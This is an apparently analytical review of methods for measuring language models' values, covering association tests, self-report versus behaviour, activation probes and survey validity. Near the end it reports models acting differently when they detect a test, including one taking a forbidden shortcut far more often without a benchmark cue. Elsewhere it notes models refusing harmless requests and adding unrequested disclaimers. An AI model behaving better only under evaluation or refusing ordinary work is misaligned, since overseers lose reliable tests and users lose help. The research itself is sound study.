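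They then repeated the test with words unrelated to social groups. People rate "cause" and "restore" as neutral, but "cause" often appears near words like "damage" and "restore" near words like "peace". Models tended to pair words like "cause" with bad things and words like "restore" with good things, and reasoning did not significantly change this in any model family. So reasoning doesn't seem to weaken associations in general. It may help GPT and Claude models identify lists about race or gender and apply what they learned in training. Reasoning had its largest effect on the stereotype linking race and guilt, and almost no effect on skin tone, where words like "dark" and "light" have many ordinary uses.

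These results don't rule out concealment, since reasoning could also give a model time to hide a bias. Analysing what the models wrote while reasoning might have helped to separate the two explanations, but Apsel and Jones did not do this.

The last two explanations in the table seem the most likely, and both could be true. The word test gives no criterion for the pairings, so it is reasonable to read the task as asking for the familiar pattern, as many of the Dutch participants apparently did. A researcher could easily check this by giving the same list with three instructions: the original one, one that asks for the pairings most people would expect, and one that asks for fair pairings and allows "neither". If the first two produce the same answers and the third removes the bias, the original test mostly measures knowledge of the stereotype. That knowledge could still do harm if it affected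 the model's advice about whom to hire, but showing this requires a test of behaviour.

### Where similarity ratings fit

Similarity ratings are implicit only in that they are indirect. A model can deliberate about a rating as easily as about a word pairing, and rating how similar two value words are isn't an ordinary task in which a value could guide a choice.

The Word Embedding Association Test is the indirect test most like similarity ratings and concept maps. According to the survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), it uses cosine similarity to measure how strongly words for a group are associated with words for an attribute, for example whether "woman" is closer than "man" to "family". A concept map made from embeddings also uses cosine similarity. Bai and colleagues compared embedding association scores with GPT-4's word pairings and found a correlation of 0.36 across individual prompts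 and 0.72 after averaging the prompts for each stereotype. They used embeddings from other OpenAI models because GPT-4's were not available. The two methods evidently detect some of the same associations, but neither can replace the other.

Many of the word tests include words like "wonderful" and "awful", so the results at least show which group the model links with good things. A rating of how similar loyalty is to obedience includes no such comparison. A researcher could add one by asking how similar each value is to "important" and to "worthless", which would rank the values in a way that a concept map does not. But a high score for loyalty might still mean only that the model knows most people consider loyalty important.

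## Do concept maps or stated values predict what a model does?

In most studies, stated values predict a model's behaviour only weakly, and hardly anyone has tested whether concept maps predict it. The best evidence for similarity comes from an experiment in which training models to follow one rule also changed how well they followed others, and similarity between value vectors predicted part of that change. Measures fitted to a model's own choices predict behaviour better, but a researcher has to observe those choices first.

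### Associations, self-reports and choices

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) reports three tests of altruism on 24 models. In a version of the word association test, the models sorted 32 words, such as "generous" and "greedy", under "self-interest" or "other-interest". In a self-report, they rated 15 statements about their own altruism from 1 to 7. In the test of behaviour, they made 17 choices, such as whether to spend a free Saturday relaxing or helping a neighbour move. Each model made every choice three times, and its score was the share of choices that favoured other people.

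| Tests compared | Correlation across models | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Word test and choices | 0.22 | −0.19 to 0.57 |
| Word test and self-report | 0.34 | −0.06 to 0.65 |
| Self-report and choices | 0.36 | −0.04 to 0.66 |

None of these correlations is statistically significant, but the intervals are so wide that self-report could be unrelated to the choices or could predict them fairly well. In a pilot with eight models, the correlation between the word test and the choices was −0.63, which shows how unstable such correlations are in small samples.

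The word test was unlikely to predict what a model does. "Generous" roughly means acting in other people's interest, so a model can sort it correctly just by knowing the word, and 42% of the models scored above 0.9 out of 1. Andric accepts that the test measures the meanings of words rather than unconscious attitudes, which makes the result relevant to concept maps. Nearly all the models knew which words go with altruism, but their share of altruistic choices ranged from 48% to 85%.

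The choices are a rough measure too. Each scenario counts for about 6 percentage points, and the standard deviation between models was 8.8 points, or about one and a half scenarios. The models were also giving advice to a friend, so the test scored their recommendations. When the pilot offered a balanced option, every model chose it every time, so the final test shows what models pick when the answer they prefer isn't available.

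Andric's main conclusion, that models overestimate their altruism, relies on comparing two percentages that measure different things. The 77.5% that models claim is an average rating converted from a seven-point scale, while the 65.6% for their behavior is a share of choices. Someone can give 6 out of 7 to a statement about enjoying helping others without meaning that they would donate all of their last $100.

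### Behaviour rated by people

Earlier studies gave models questionnaires written for people, so a poor match between answers and behaviour could simply mean that human traits don't suit models. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) instead wrote 300 items about things that models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times, and the answers grouped into five traits.

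To measure behaviour, Contreras gave the models 20 ordinary requests and collected five replies to each request from each model, 2,500 in all. Three language models acting as judges rated all 2,500 for the same five traits, and 151 people rated 300 of them.

| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and model judges | Human ratings and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts to and engages with the user) | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
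| Deference (stays in scope, withholds judgment) | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (cautious, refuses ambiguous requests) | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (original and opinionated) | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (disclaimers, preambles, extra offers) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

Noise in the human ratings limits the correlation here too, to roughly the square root of the ratings' reliability. For verbosity, the reliability was 0.31, so the maximum was about 0.56, and the observed correlation of 0.40 was most of that. For guardedness, the reliability was 0.62 and the maximum about 0.79, but the observed correlation was −0.14. People could see that some models were more cautious than others, but the models' self-descriptions did not predict which. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people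 rated it slightly above average.

The questionnaire was highly reliable, with an internal consistency of at least 0.93 for every trait, so reliability doesn't guarantee predictive validity. Part of the failure to predict behavior may come from the format, since models may respond differently to surveys than they do in conversation. Contreras also wrote items that described a scenario and offered four responses, and the models' ranking on these items was unrelated to their ranking on the rating items (average correlation −0.07).

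For responsiveness, self-reports agreed much better with model judges' ratings than with people's ratings of the same behaviour. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.04, without correction for multiple tests), but if it is real, relying on model judges would have misled a researcher into concluding that the self-reports were valid.

### The value-action gap

Contreras measured habits of conversation, which are quite different from values like benevolence and power. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, tested 56 of Schwartz's values in 132 settings, such as health in Nigeria or politics in Germany. They asked seven models whether they agreed with each value in each setting, then asked each model to choose between two actions, one expressing the value and one rejecting it.

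They scored consistency with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2r / (2r + u)

Here r is the number of cases in which the model rejected the value both times, and u is the number of mismatches. GPT-4o-mini had the best average score, 0.56, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had the worst, 0.18. These scores are low partly because F1 excludes the cases in which a model accepted the value both times, which are the majority. Suppose that out of 100 values a model accepts 74 both times, rejects 10 both times and is inconsistent about 16. Its F1 is 20/36, or 0.56, although its answers match 84% of the time.

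The raw mismatch rates in the study were between 14% and 19%. If the 16 mismatches in the example are evenly split, the model rejects 18 values in each task, and two unrelated sets of answers with that rejection rate would match about 70% of the time. So stated values do help predict the chosen actions, but less than an 84% match suggests.

Some of the mismatches are also doubtful, because a model can look inconsistent when the action is a poor example of the value. In one, a model disagreed with "social power" in the workplace in India but chose to make decisions for its team, delegate tasks and enforce deadlines, which are ordinary parts of a manager's job. In another, a model endorsed loyalty but chose to criticise members of its religious group "rather than showing unwavering support for them in every instance", as many loyal people would.

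*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) replaced the two options with free conversation. For each of 4,941 requests for advice, a model first said whether its advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of Schwartz's ten values, and then wrote the advice. Other models judged which values the advice supported. On a shared set of 500 requests, four models had F1 scores between 0.44 and 0.48 for the match between stated and judged values, against about 0.30 for random answers. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering lowered the score in three of the four and raised it slightly in Gemini 3 Flash.

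These scores probably understate the models' consistency. The scoring treats any value the advice doesn't mention as neutral. If a model says it would encourage six values but then writes a short reply about only two of them, it gets four mismatches. The judges' errors also lower the scores.

Neither study required a choice between values. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) did, by turning 3,000 Reddit posts into questions with four possible actions, each expressing a different value. It compared how often ten models chose each of Schwartz's ten values with the models' answers to a standard values questionnaire. The average correlation was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for 47 people who did the same tasks, so a gap between stated and chosen values isn't unique to models.

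The models' choices were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair. The models differed too little for a concept map, or any other test, to predict differences in their behaviour. The similarity may partly come from the questions. If the action written for benevolence is usually more sensible than the one written for power, any competent adviser will choose it more often. The average person's choices also correlated with the models' at 0.99, which fits this explanation.

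How well stated values predict choices also depends on which answers a researcher allows. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to compare 16 values in pairs, then ranked the same values by the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When the models had to pick a side in both tasks, the two rankings for Llama 3.1 405B correlated at about 0.2. When the models could answer "equal" or "depends" in the value comparisons, and the researchers dropped those answers, the correlation rose to about 0.7. It rose for many other models too, presumably because the remaining answers reflected stronger preferences.

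When the models could also answer "depends" in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. They declined to choose so often that there were few choices left from which to rank their values, so the low correlation doesn't show that they acted against their stated values. Putting a model's own stated ranking in its prompt before the dilemmas didn't reliably help either, and the Claude models consistently became less faithful to their rankings.

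### When similarity predicts a change in behaviour

None of these studies used a concept map. Andy Liu's *Mapping the Space of LLM Values* (2026), a research note about the side effects of training, comes closest to testing one. Liu took nine rules from AI companies' published principles, such as "don't tell white lies" and "don't use stereotypes", and trained a separate copy of a small open model, OLMo-2 7B, to follow each one. The training examples were conversations in which the rule conflicted with something else, such as the user's autonomy. Liu then measured how often each copy followed the other eight rules.

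The effect of training on rule i on the model's behaviour under rule j is

M(i, j) = (a(i, j) − a(∅, j)) / (1 − a(∅, j))

where a(i, j) is how often the copy trained on rule i follows rule j, and a(∅, j) is how often the original model does. Suppose the original model avoids white lies in 40% of the test conversations, and the copy trained to avoid stereotypes does so in 55%. The spillover is 0.15/0.60, or 0.25, so the training closed a quarter of the gap to perfect behaviour.

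The formula makes small changes look large when the original model behaves well. If the original model follows a rule 90% of the time, a rise to 92.5% also counts as 0.25, while a fall to 80% counts as −1. Random errors in those cases can therefore greatly affect the scores.

Each copy was trained on one of the nine rules and scored on the other eight, which gives 72 spillover scores. Liu compared these scores with the cosines between the rules' value vectors and with several other predictors.

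| Predictor of the spillover | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Repeating the training with a different split of the data | 0.8 |
| Training a different model, Tulu 3.1 8B, on the same rules | About 0.63 |
| Cosines between value vectors | About 0.32 |

The first two rows show how predictable the spillover is, since even repeating the experiment doesn't reproduce it exactly. The cosines predicted it about half as well as training a new model did, with a small fraction of the effort. They also did significantly better than sentence embeddings of the rules, which suggests that the activations contain useful information beyond the rules' wording.

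This is evidence for a version of the organisation reading, because Liu measured the spillover in conversations rather than on another map. A company that wanted to train a model to be more honest could use the cosines to guess which other behaviours might change.

But the evidence is weak. The cosine between two rules is the same in either order, so there are only 36 cosines for the 72 scores. A correlation of 0.32 would have a p-value of about 0.006 with 72 independent observations, but about 0.06 with 36. The true number of independent observations is even smaller, because all the cosines come from the same nine rules. Shuffling the nine rules would give a fairer test.

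The rules also fall into three groups, concerning misinformation, discrimination and the user's relationship with the model. Any measure that distinguished between these groups would probably predict some of the spillover. The vectors worked best when Liu extracted them from conversations generated the same way as the test conversations, which Liu acknowledges may have improved their performance.

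Even a much higher correlation would not show that the cosines measure the model's priorities. They predict how training on one rule changes behaviour under another, not which rule the model followed most often before that training.

Abootorabi and colleagues found that when a steering method's value vectors fitted the Schwartz circle well, steering a model towards one value also tended to strengthen compatible values and weaken opposing ones. This is less surprising than Liu's result, because adding one vector to a model's activations is nearly the same as adding another that points in a similar direction.

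Their results also show that a model can change its behaviour without any such structure. Some methods search directly for a vector that produces the desired answers. In the pre-trained version of Qwen 3.5 9B, these vectors hardly matched the circle (correlations of 0.03 to 0.12) but steered the model towards the target value about as well. The best match with the circle also fell from 0.51 to 0.33 after instruction tuning, and people mostly use instruction-tuned models.

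### Does human-like similarity help a system learn values?

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) made an older argument for similarity in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*. They proposed that a system that judges similarity as people do will learn human values faster and make fewer harmful mistakes while learning.

The researchers gave a simple learning program a similarity matrix for 50 actions, such as "steal a quarter from the store keeper". The program repeatedly chose an action, received a score based on people's moral ratings, and used the matrix to estimate the scores of similar actions. As a simplified example, suppose it has learned that stealing the quarter scores 10 and paying for a coffee scores 70. If refusing to pay a taxi has a similarity of 0.8 to the theft and 0.2 to the coffee, the program predicts a score of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 70 = 22.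 If the two similarities were reversed, it would predict 58 and might well try refusing to pay.

The researchers took matrices from 20 language and embedding models. The more closely a matrix matched human similarity judgments, the better the program did on actions it had not tried before, with a correlation of 0.63 for morality. The correlation was also positive for eight other qualities, including honesty and loyalty, but −0.24 for difficulty. As a check, they tried a matrix based on the length of each description. On new actions, the program averaged a moral score of 52 with that matrix and 71 with the human one.

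This is a good argument that human-like similarity helps a system learn values, but it doesn't show which values the system has. A human-like map would help the program learn bad values just as efficiently. If the scores in the example were reversed, so that theft earned 90 and paying earned 30, the same matrix would predict 78 for cheating the taxi driver.

Wynn and colleagues also let nine language models choose the actions themselves, and the correlation between human-like similarity and the moral score was only 0.1. The models almost never chose immoral actions, which left little variation to predict.

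### Measures fitted to choices

A researcher who wants to predict a model's choices can start from other choices. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, a researcher named Tim did this with an existing set of 43,960 questions, each of which sets two of 3,302 values against each other. An automatic grader had scored how strongly each model's answer expressed the two values. Tim used these scores to give every value a strength θ for each model, so that

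probability that value A beats value B = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ(A) − θ(B)))

This is the Bradley-Terry model. Tim's version also corrects for questions worded to favour one value. For Grok-4, "dramatic craft" had a strength of 3.69 and "narrative restraint" had −3.41. The difference of 7.10 implies that dramatic craft wins more than 99.9% of the time. For GPT-4.1 mini, the difference was 1.73, which implies about 85%.

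Tim fitted the rankings to 90% of the comparisons and used them to predict the rest, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The rankings were right 88.1% of the time for Grok-4 and 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 62.4% for o4-mini. So some models have a fairly stable order of priorities in this kind of question, while a single ranking explains little of what others choose.

The rankings partly carried over to longer conversations. For 20 pairs of values, they predicted better than chance which value a model would express more strongly. They predicted differences between models less well, and only for some pairs of models. Rewriting borderline requests to appeal to a model's top-ranked values generally didn't make the model more likely to comply.

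A measure based on activations can also be fitted to choices. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* reports an experiment in which Gemma 3 27B repeatedly chose between two tasks from a pool of 10,000. The researcher used these choices to score how much the model preferred each task, then trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts this score from the model's activations when it reads one task on its own.

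On new tasks, the predicted scores correlated with the actual ones at 0.86, and the probe identified the task that the model would choose 77% of the time. When the researcher left a whole topic out of the training data, the correlation for that topic still averaged 0.82, which suggests that the probe was not just recognising topics that the model favours, such as mathematics, or avoids, such as harmful requests. A similar probe trained on sentence embeddings reached only 0.35.

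These figures aren't directly comparable with Liu's 0.32, because predicting a choice from thousands of similar choices is easier than predicting the side effects of training. More importantly, rankings and probes show which option a model prefers, and a concept map doesn't. A model's choices show where the wave around the Schwartz circle peaks.

### Testing copies with known priorities

Psychologists often check a test by giving it to groups they already know to be different. For example, people diagnosed with depression should score higher on a depression questionnaire than people without the diagnosis. This check, called known-groups validity, would be the most direct test of the priority reading because a researcher can create the groups.

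In the experiment, a researcher would train some copies of one model to put benevolence before power and others to do the opposite, then confirm the difference with dilemmas unlike the training examples. Next, the researcher would make a concept map from each copy and check whether maps from copies with the same priority resemble each other more than maps from copies with different priorities do.

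Any training will change a model slightly, so the researcher needs more than one copy of each kind. Three of each would be too few for a significant result, for the same reason as with the six moral foundations, so the minimum is four.

Both groups should also train on texts that discuss power and benevolence equally often. Otherwise the maps might separate the copies by the topics in their training texts rather than by the value they prioritize. The researcher should also ask each copy directly what it values, because the maps add information only if they separate the groups better than the answers do.

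If the maps form two clusters, a researcher can tell that the copies differ, but not which cluster puts power first. To support the priority reading, the researcher would need a rule, fixed in advance, that identifies each copy's priority from its map alone. The reading fails if the copies give opposite advice but have the same map, as models X and Y did in the earlier example.

No study appears to have run this test on a concept map. Liu trained model copies with different priorities and measured their behaviour, but didn't report a separate map for each copy. Rozen and colleagues gave models different values through prompts, but combined the answers into one circle.

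*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* comes closest to testing this, although it tested the preference probe rather than a concept map. The researcher used prompts to give Gemma new tastes, such as a hatred of cheese, and confirmed that its choices changed. The new preferences correlated at only 0.11 with the original ones. The probe was trained only on the original choices, but its predictions from the activations under the new prompts still correlated at 0.63 with the new preferences.

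The researcher also had the model play four characters. The probe's predictions correlated with the character's choices at 0.74 for a practical Midwesterner, 0.73 for a lover of beauty, 0.38 for a villain, and −0.16 for a sadist whose favourite tasks were harmful requests. The probe failed on the character whose priorities differed most from the model's usual ones, which is the most important case for a safety test to catch. Training probes on several characters raised the average correlation from 0.49 to 0.71 with the same amount of data, so a test of concept maps should also include copies of the model with very unusual priorities.

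## Which validity problems do all tests of model values share?

Every test of a model's values, whether it uses ratings, dilemmas or activations, depends on texts that a researcher chose. The result may be affected by the wording of those texts, by the test's presence in the training data, or by signs that the model is being tested. Even without these problems, the researcher usually has no correct answer to compare the result with.

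### Wording and format

A model's answer to a survey question can change when only the question's layout changes. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 206 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as family, religion and politics. The paper compared three common ways of getting an answer from a model: reading the probabilities it gives to option labels such as "A", reading the probabilities it gives to whole answers such as "A. Strongly agree", and having it write an answer ten times.

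They then varied the style of the prompt, the order of the options and the labels (such as 0 to 3 instead of A to D). These changes don't affect what the question means, but all three methods often gave different answers afterwards. Scoring whole answers was the most stable method, and larger models were more stable than smaller ones. Some models treat "A" and "A" with a space before it as different units of text, and reading the wrong one could change more than half of the answers.

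A method can give stable results and still be uninformative, so the researchers also compared the models' answers with how the models rated related actions. Most correlations were between 0.1 and 0.3, as weak as the other links between stated values and behavior.

The usual remedy is to average over several prompts, orders and sets of labels. This works when the changes shift answers randomly, but some wording shifts them in a particular direction. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models pairs of political questions that differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the seven open models and 4.2% for the three closed ones. The closed models differed greatly on multiple-choice questions, where GPT-6 Luna switched sides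 in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%.

The researchers also tried loaded premises, such as that immigration puts pressure on public services or that it contributes to economic growth. These moved answers by 1.14 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.74 for contested terms. However, a model could consistently believe both claims about immigration, so part of the larger effect may be agreement with each.

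Averaging a model's answers to two loaded questions could produce a moderate position that the model expresses under neither wording. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues recommend reporting how far, and in which direction, a model's answers move, alongside its answers to neutral questions. Researchers who map values could similarly swap "obedience" for "discipline", which can describe the same conduct but sounds better to many people. If the swap moves the point a long way on the map, the map partly reflects how flattering the word is.

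### The right averages with the wrong relations

Many studies compare a model's average answer to each survey question with the average human answer. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, shows that this comparison can hide large differences in how the answers are related to each other.

Suppose four people rate two statements from 1 to 10. One is that religion should play a larger role in society, and the other is that mothers of young children should stay at home. A model rates the same statements in four separate sessions.

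| | Religion | Mothers at home |
|---|---|---|
| Four people | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 2, 4, 6, 8 |
| Four sessions of the model | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 8, 6, 4, 2 |

The people and the model gave exactly the same set of ratings to each statement, so comparing them one statement at a time shows perfect agreement. But the people who favoured a larger role for religion also wanted mothers at home (a correlation of 1), while the model's sessions show the opposite pattern (a correlation of −1).

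Libovický's measure, the self-correlation distance, detects this difference. The researcher correlates every pair of questions across people, does the same across the model's sessions, and compares the two tables:

distance = √( Σ(r(model) − r(human))² )

The sum runs over all cells of the table. In the example, the two off-diagonal cells each differ by 2, so the distance is √(4 + 4), or 2.83.

Libovický used 143 questions from the World Values Survey and four fairly small open models. When a Mistral model reasoned before each answer, its average answers differed from American ones by a mean squared difference of only 0.022, which is within the range between Western countries (0.009 to 0.024). Yet its self-correlation distance from Americans was 1.62, while the distances between human populations ranged from 0.64 to 0.95. Llama 3 matched the American averages less well, at 0.059, but its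 self-correlation distance was smaller, at 1.29. (The published distances must be scaled down, since the diagonal of ones would by itself give a table of 143 questions a size of about 12. They are useful only for comparison with one another.)

The Mistral model's answers also predicted each other too well. The overall strength of the correlations between them was 2.80, compared with about 1.66 for people.

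This comparison has the same weakness as the Q-sort maps. It treats differences between sessions of one model as differences between people. Correlations from a few dozen sessions are also noisier than those from over a thousand people, and noise increases the distance. A large distance is therefore good evidence that the sessions don't behave like a human population, but weaker evidence about how the model relates one value to another.

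Libovický recommends letting models reason before they answer, sampling dozens of answers, and reporting several measures. When the Mistral model always chose the most likely next word instead of sampling, its difference from the American averages rose from 0.022 to 0.188.

### Tests built for people

A questionnaire written for people may measure something else in a model. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a 300-item personality questionnaire and 24 tests of risk-taking. They compared the personality results with those of 20,993 people.

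The personality questionnaire contains ordinary items, such as "I worry about things", and reversed items, such as "I keep my cool". An anxious person should agree with the first and disagree with the second. A respondent who favours high numbers whatever the question will agree with both. The researchers represent an answer as

answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait (here, anxiety), and b is the respondent's bias towards one end of the scale. For ordinary items k is 1, and for reversed items it is −1. A researcher can therefore estimate the trait from the difference between the two kinds of answer, and the bias from their average. The table shows two invented respondents on a five-point scale.

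| Respondent | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" | Estimated trait | Estimated bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious person | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Model that favours high numbers | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

If the questionnaire had only ordinary items, both respondents would score 4 and look equally anxious.

People who agreed more with the ordinary items agreed less with the reversed ones, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 for the five personality traits. Among models, the correlations were positive, between 0.61 and 0.81. Bias explained 81% to 90% of the differences between models, compared with 9% to 16% of the differences between people. Commercial models were less biased than open ones, but still biased.

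These percentages apply only to differences between models. If all the models had similar personalities, personality would explain little of those differences, even if it were real. But the study shows that comparing models on such questionnaires is risky, even when reliability is high. The models' internal consistency was between 0.85 and 0.96 on tests with few or no reversed items, which psychologists would normally consider good, but on balanced tests their answers to different items were almost unrelated.

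By contrast, *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) concludes that models have coherent and relatively stable psychological profiles. The two findings are compatible because a bias can also be stable, and Meyer and colleagues found that it was, at least within the same type of test. A stable profile could therefore reflect either a bias or psychological traits.

Meyer and colleagues propose correcting for this bias by using equal numbers of ordinary and reversed items. They did not test values, where the danger may be smaller. The standard questionnaires based on Schwartz's theory have no reversed items, but researchers usually subtract each respondent's average rating from each of their scores. This removes any bias that is the same for every item, so such a bias can't affect the ranking of the values. Similarity ratings are also partly protected, because adding 10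 points to every score doesn't change their order. Neither argument works if the bias is stronger for some questions than for others, or if many answers are already at the end of the scale.

A deeper problem, which balanced items don't solve, is that a human trait may have no counterpart in a model. "I like to go to parties" doesn't make sense for a respondent that can't go to one. Ye and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using psychological terms to refer only to patterns in a model's output, but "benevolence" is a poor name for a pattern that appears only in a questionnaire.

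Statistical methods borrowed from psychology can mislead researchers who study language models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* examines methods that identify human abilities from patterns in test scores. Applied to language models, these methods tend to produce a dominant factor that mostly reflects model size. A researcher who finds a "value dimension" across many models would need to check that it doesn't just separate large models from small ones, or one company's models from another's.

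### Familiar questions and desirable answers

The standard questionnaires have probably been in models' training data for years, along with articles explaining how to score them. A model can therefore give a typical pattern of answers by recalling the test. Outsiders can't easily measure how much this matters because developers rarely publish their training data.

Meyer and colleagues found that the models' average bias was 0.30 on the personality tests and 0.51 on the risk tests. They suggest that training data may contain more about personality tests and how people answer them. If so, the models look more human on the personality tests partly because those tests are familiar. But the two kinds of test also differ in other ways, such as their format, so the gap doesn't prove that familiarity is the cause.

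Social desirability is a separate problem that reversed items don't remove. A model trained to seem calm will disagree with "I worry about things" and agree with "I keep my cool", as a calm person would. In the equation, this shifts θ and leaves b at zero. The result looks like a trait, and in a sense it may be one if the model also behaves calmly elsewhere. The score is misleading if the model gives the desirable answer only on questionnaires, as the older models that changed their answers when they recognised a personality test may have done.

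One remedy is to force trade-offs between equally attractive values, as dilemmas and Q-sorts do. Another is to write new questions that don't resemble questionnaire items.

### Checking new questions against people

Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Portrait*, took the second approach. They collected 104 requests for advice or opinions from chatbot conversations, Reddit and the newspaper column Dear Abby, then had GPT-4o write five replies to each, which made 520 items. A model taking the test rates on a six-point scale how similar each reply is to its "own thoughts".

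It is hard to know which value each test item measures. In other datasets, annotators or language models label the values they see in a text. But a reply can sound traditional without especially appealing to people who value tradition. Han and colleagues checked samples from two such datasets and found that the labels matched the values of the people who identified with the texts for only 5% of items in one and 10% in the other.

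*Value Portrait* therefore had an average of 46 people rate how much they identified with each reply and fill in a 21-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire. A reply counted as an item for tradition, for example, if people who cared more about tradition tended to identify with it more. The correlation had to be at least 0.3, with a p-value below 0.05.

This is a clear improvement on guessing what a text expresses, but some of the items probably passed by chance. Testing 520 replies against ten values takes 5,200 comparisons. With 46 raters, about 4% of unrelated pairs, or about 220, would have a correlation of 0.3 or more in either direction. The researchers found 549 such pairs, so up to two fifths of them could be accidental. Averaging over many items reduces the effect of these chance correlations, and a second group of raters could help identify which items to keep.

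The larger limitation is that the researchers validated the items on people. For example, people who value tradition might tend to like a reply that recommends asking one's grandparents for advice. A model might rate the same reply highly because it is polite and sensible, or because GPT-4o wrote it in a familiar style. The correlation among people therefore doesn't show what a model's high rating means.

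Han and colleagues tested 44 models, which tended to score high on benevolence, security and self-direction, and low on tradition, power and achievement. This profile plausibly describes a helpful chatbot, but it is still a form of stated values, because the models rate replies instead of writing their own. One way to validate the items for models would be to test them on copies of a model with known priorities.

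### Models that notice the test

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual, as a person may when they know an examiner is watching. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. If developers can rely less on monitoring a model in use, they depend more on tests before release, so it matters more whether the model behaves differently in a test.

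A model's awareness that it is being tested affects a test's validity only if it changes the result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Mythos 5.2, which found that Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 were more aware of their situation than Anthropic's other recent models. In 43% of transcripts, another model judged from Mythos 5.2's internal states that awareness of a test had shaped one of its choices. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. But as cheema points out, these percentages don't show whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

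In a small experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without that sentence and 7% of runs with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the figures come from a single task. Still, a fall as large as the one for Fable 5.2 would make a test of conduct a poor guide to what the model does when it sees no sign of a test.

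Similarity questions might partly avoid this problem. A question about how alike loyalty and obedience are doesn't look like a test of good behaviour, and it isn't obvious which answer would make the model look good. No study discussed here has tested this conjecture, and there are reasons to doubt it. A long series of ratings is plainly a test of something, and a capable model may recognise a list of Schwartz's values.

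A researcher could easily test the conjecture by collecting one set of ratings with no explanation and another after telling the model that the ratings will measure its values. The conjecture gains support if the two similarity matrices differ no more than matrices from two runs of the same prompt. But the model might respond as if it were being tested even without the explanation, so a small difference wouldn't prove that it had answered naturally.

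### Judging answers that have no answer key

Researchers can't check the results of a values test the way they can check a model's arithmetic, because nobody has a list of the model's true values. Agreement with people doesn't show that the results are correct, because people disagree with each other and a model's values could differ from all of theirs.

Economists have a similar problem when they survey households about the value of a cleaner river, since nobody sells cleaner rivers. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, recommend borrowing the methods of stated-preference economics, which studies such surveys. The main idea is to check whether answers change when they should. For example, support for a policy should fall as its cost rises, and a policy that delivers everything another does and more should be valued at least as highly.

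Survey researchers also ask whether a survey rewards honest answers and whether respondents believe their answers matter. For a language model, the corresponding questions are whether it flatters the user and whether it notices that it is being tested.

Alexander and Kling gave six models a published survey about water quality. The models advised a household on whether to vote for a clean-up, at ten levels of annual tax from $20 to $3,000 and three levels of income. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed the simplest test by recommending a yes vote in all 600 of its first-round answers for a household earning $75,000, whatever the tax. GPT-4o mini still recommended voting yes 87% of the time at $3,000. Support from the two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, fell as the tax rose, reaching 0% and 8% at $3,000.

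Other models failed less obviously. In five of eight comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued cleaning up a whole region less than cleaning up only the household's local area within it. Some of these differences could be noise, but for a low-income household, Sonnet 4.5 valued the regional cleanup at $919 and the local cleanup at $1,620, a statistically significant difference.

A model that passes every such test may still give bad advice because, as Alexander and Kling say, the tests show that answers are coherent, not that they are correct. Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every test the researchers could score, but their valuations averaged about four and six times the human estimates, respectively. A model could also pass some of the tests by following a simple rule, such as always offering a fixed share of income, without weighing costs and benefits.

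A model can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to its values. The researchers always listed "No" before "Yes", so Haiku's constant support for the tax might come from a preference for the second option. They plan to repeat the survey with the order reversed. Haiku did give different answers in another format. When the researchers asked for the highest acceptable tax, its typical answers were between $575 and $1,650, although it had recommended voting for a tax of $3,000.

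### When a better option loses

The same approach can test a model's priorities. If a model prefers A to B, and A+ is a better version of A, it should also prefer A+ to B. Otherwise its preferences are circular, because it prefers A+ to A, A to B, and B to A+.

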